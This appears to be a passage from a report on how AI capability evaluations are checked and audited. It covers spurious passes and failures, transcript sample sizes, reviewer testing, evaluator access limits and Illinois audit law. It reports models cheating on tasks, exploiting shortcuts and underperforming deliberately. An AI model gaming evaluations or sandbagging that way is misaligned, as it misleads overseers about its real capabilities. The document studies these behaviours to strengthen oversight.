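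A written procedure can also make use of skill without describing it. Kahneman and Klein recommend the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member takes two minutes to write down why. People think of more problems when they treat the failure as certain, and the exercise makes it easier to voice doubts that a group would otherwise suppress. Before publishing a score, a team could imagine that the score has turned out to be spurious and write down why. The quality of the answers would still depend on the team's expertise.

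### Unwritten, unwritable or out of date

Someone who says a checklist can't capture this skill may mean that nobody has written it down yet, that nobody could, or that a written version would soon be out of date. The evidence for these claims differs a lot.

Much of the skill is very likely still unwritten. Professional training for chick sexers in America began in 1934, yet none of the sexers Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed 50 years later recalled a simple diagram of the main cue. Guides to AI evaluation have existed for only a few years, and the experts who write them probably omit decisions, as the surgeons did.

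The claim that nobody could write expert judgment down has much weaker support. The skills of chick sexers and nurses both seemed impossible to put into words until researchers asked them the right questions. Polanyi shows that applying any text takes skill beyond the text itself, but not that a careful reader can't acquire that skill. The uneven results from the τ-bench rubric might mean that its wording relies on expertise nobody can spell out, or only that it needed a few more examples.

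The best-supported claim is that written versions go out of date. The keyword list that Dubois and colleagues used to find refusals failed partly because different generations of models refuse in different words. Methods for detecting contamination have a similar problem, because further training can hide a leak, as Wang and colleagues found. New problems also become common. METR's 2024 guidelines describe in detail how models fail through bad habits but deal only briefly with undeserved passes, which they mostly treat as bugs or memorization. By June 2025, METR was reporting increasingly clear cases from the previous few months of models trying to cheat on its tasks.

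An expert's intuition also goes out of date, so experts aren't always preferable to lists. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters whose experience of other fires hadn't prepared them for a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its steel. Likewise, an evaluator who learned on 2024 models may be too quick to suspect memorization when a model's first draft is flawless. A list at least has a date on it, so readers can tell how old it is.

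## How can an audit show that results were properly checked?

An evaluator who checks only the failures or only the passes can bias a score, even if a reviewer would find every correction justified. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 tasks, but ten of those end in spurious failures and ten tasks beyond its ability end in spurious successes. The recorded score is still 50%. If the evaluator investigates only the failures and corrects all ten spurious ones, the score rises to 60%, whereas doing the same with only the passes lowers it to 40%.

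Developers have a reason to investigate scores that make their models look unsafe or harder to sell, such as high scores on dangerous tasks or low scores on useful ones. Honest evaluators can also check selectively, because they usually find faults by investigating surprising results. If they investigate only those results, their corrected scores will drift toward what they expected.

A review can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts. OpenAI recommends that reports show which successes the reviewers disqualified and why. Readers also need to know whether the reviewers examined the failures as closely.

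Evaluators can limit this bias by deciding before they see the scores which transcripts to read, sampling from both passes and failures, and publishing both the original and corrected scores.

### A rule against lowering the score

Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators have some discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat because of spurious failures, but they must not use it to lower the total score. METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. This rule suits tests for dangerous abilities, where the developer benefits from a low score, but it gives no protection when the developer wants a high one.

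Under the rule, evaluators can still correct spurious successes by dropping a memorized task or repairing a faulty one. These corrections may lower the score and set off the warning, but the evaluators can explain that in their report.

These rules don't clearly cover some kinds of cheating. METR's current definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs and using strategies that the task forbids. A model that uses a forbidden strategy on a task without bugs may not have memorized anything, so neither of the 2024 exceptions clearly applies. METR's standard method now goes beyond the 2024 rule by counting both kinds of cheating as failures, which can only lower the score.

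The rule also can't detect a score that rises by luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, and evaluators mistake 20 real failures for spurious ones and rerun them. About ten will pass by chance. Rerunning every attempt at the affected tasks, including those that passed, would remove this bias.

### What an outside reviewer can confirm

Under METR's procedure, an outside reviewer reads the test-set transcripts and confirms that each failed run has a written explanation. The reviewer also checks the evaluators' grounds for leaving the failure uncorrected:

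- it didn't appear on the practice tasks;
- it was a real failure that they had tried to fix there without success;
- it was a tradeoff that they had fixed there, but the fix didn't carry over to the test set; or
- it remained after they had dealt with the five biggest causes of failure.

The reviewer is meant to check both that the failure is new and that it is real or a tradeoff. But METR's guidelines ask for "at least one" of these conditions, so read literally, they let a reviewer accept a spurious failure just because it is new. This is probably a drafting slip, since METR elsewhere tells evaluators to correct every spurious failure.

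A reviewer can easily confirm that an explanation exists, but judging whether it is right takes the same skill as writing it. The procedure also requires no explanation for a run with a perfect score. A reviewer could therefore approve an evaluation full of spurious successes.

The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find a large gain within a week. METR says that, ideally, another team would later try to beat the score.

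That later test would give evaluators some of the feedback they usually lack. But a team that hasn't looked hard for improvements can honestly sign the declaration, and a second team may miss the same fault as the first. Since the second team is trying to raise the score, it also has little reason to look for undeserved passes.

Publishing transcripts lets many more people review an evaluation. According to CAISI, the SWE-bench project keeps logs of leaderboard submissions, so when people learned that agents could find fixes in the version history, they could assess the effect on the leaderboard. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, which CAISI had been allowing. For evaluators who can't publish transcripts, CAISI suggests sharing the test configuration and the review method.

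### How many transcripts are enough?

Mohl and colleagues calculate how many randomly sampled transcripts a reviewer must read without finding a fault to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

If 5% of transcripts contain a fault and the reader catches 80% of faults, the chance of finding one in a random transcript is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The chance of finding nothing is 0.96 for one transcript and 0.96ⁿ for *n* independent transcripts. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05:

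0.96ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.96 ≈ 73.4.

The reader therefore needs 74 transcripts, or about 75. For a scanner that catches half of the faults, 0.975 replaces 0.96 and the answer is 119, or about 120. The same formula gives these sample sizes for lower fault rates:

| Fault rate to rule out | Reader catches every fault | Reader catches 80% | Scanner catches 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
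| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

(Mohl and colleagues give 99 and 199 for the first and last entries in the 2.5% row, but those numbers fit a rate of 3%.)

The calculation assumes that someone checks every flag, so false alarms don't count as faults. The catch rates of 80% and 50% are also assumptions. The scanners that Mohl and colleagues tested caught from 17% to 93% of faults, depending on the fault and the model. At a 17% catch rate, ruling out a 5% fault rate would take 351 transcripts.

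Auditors need much larger samples to catch rare faults. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench transcripts, and even a reviewer who never missed a fault would have to read about 1,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one that rare. A clean sample is evidence only about the model and benchmark it came from, since a new model may find new ways to cheat.

Transcripts are often not independent, because repeated attempts at a broken task usually share the same fault. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with ten attempts each, and five of the tasks are broken. A reader who recognizes every fault and reads 70 transcripts chosen at random has less than a 3% chance of missing all five broken tasks. If the same reader instead reads all ten attempts at seven random tasks, the chance is 69%.

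Random sampling solves that problem, but a reader's misses can also be related. The formula treats each transcript as a fresh 80% chance of catching the fault. In practice, a reader who doesn't recognize a type of fault may miss it every time. If 80% is the chance that the reader recognizes this type at all, the chance of missing it in *n* random transcripts is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ.

That is about 22% after 74 transcripts, and it never falls below 20%. Mohl and colleagues expect dependence between transcripts to matter only modestly in most cases. This seems too optimistic for unfamiliar faults, where a second reader with a different background would probably help more than more transcripts for the first reader.

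### Testing reviewers with planted faults

To use the formula, an auditor has to know what share of faults the reader catches, and natural faults are often too rare to measure this well. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measurement takes about 100 confirmed faults. If 10% of transcripts have a fault, finding that many would require reading about 1,000. They fell short of this number themselves, with 62 confirmed cases of leaked or remembered answers and ten tool failures.

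An audit team can plant known faults in some runs, mix these with sound runs, and count how many faults the reviewers find. The sound runs show how often the reviewers raise false alarms. A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. To rule out a 5% fault rate, the reviewer would need 74 transcripts if the catch rate is 80%, but 106 if it is 56%.

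METR suggests, but does not firmly require, testing the whole evaluation procedure in a similar way with a password-locked model. If the procedure works, the locked model should score as well as the unlocked one.

No published trial appears to have used planted faults to test people who evaluate AI. Mohl and colleagues used them only to develop their scanners, not to test their five human reviewers. Planted faults also tend to be of familiar types. An organization that discovers a new type could partly avoid this problem by testing reviewers on it before publishing the discovery.

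### When access runs out

Reviewers also need enough time to investigate what they find. In its 2024 guide, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete the guide's elicitation procedure within a month, once the team was set up. It also warned that correcting failures during the test could take a lot of work.

In 2024, METR had only two weeks to test OpenAI's o1 models. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August, and a later version of o1-preview on 3 September. Testing ended on 9 September, which left six days for the later version.

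With a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than public models. After METR adapted the scaffold, it performed about as well as the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. METR therefore said it couldn't confidently put an upper bound on the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the score would have thought o1-preview was no more capable than models already on the market.

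Access was still short a year later. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator lasted more than two weeks and at most three. METR's time-horizon runs take at least one to two weeks in practice, so three weeks leaves little time to read transcripts and repair tasks.

By June 2026 the type of access had improved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the models' raw reasoning. Its report doesn't give the length of access.

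OpenAI now recommends that evaluators call a result a lower bound if they run out of time or budget while performance is still improving. In one cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget.

Access can also come with conditions on publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that the review didn't change the report's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

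METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of several developers, calls for clearer standards on what companies disclose to assessors and the public. A reader commenting on the report noted that, according to a footnote, companies could leave the process silently at any time. If companies with unfavourable results did so, the published reports would be a biased selection, even if METR had checked each one carefully.

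### What Illinois will require

In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to set safety and reporting requirements for large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois is the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The requirement applies to developers of the models that use the most computing power, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

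The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly detailed rules for the auditor but says little about how to check an evaluation:

| | What the audit rules require | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks | An audit that follows "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Whether the auditor reads transcripts or tests graders |
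| Records | Access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit; the developer keeps the full report while the model is deployed and for five more years | Whether the developer must keep transcripts |
| People | "Demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models | Whether those experts can recognize a spurious result |

The developer may restrict copying and note-taking to protect its secrets, which could make it hard to compare hundreds of transcripts. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

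The audit covers compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, including whether the developer followed its own framework. That framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities. If it commits the developer to reviewing transcripts, the auditor can check that the review took place. Without that commitment, a developer could comply while relying on a spurious score. The Act also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A claim based on a spurious failure that nobody had noticed might well qualify for this exemption.

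Auditors will also have trouble finding "generally accepted" practices for this work. NAAIMES, whose ten members include the United States, wrote its guidance for outside evaluators but did not cover how to interpret results. OpenAI's playbook is closer to what an auditor would need. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to report how they looked for shortcuts, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases affected the score. But the playbook is voluntary, and OpenAI wrote it about tests of models like its own.
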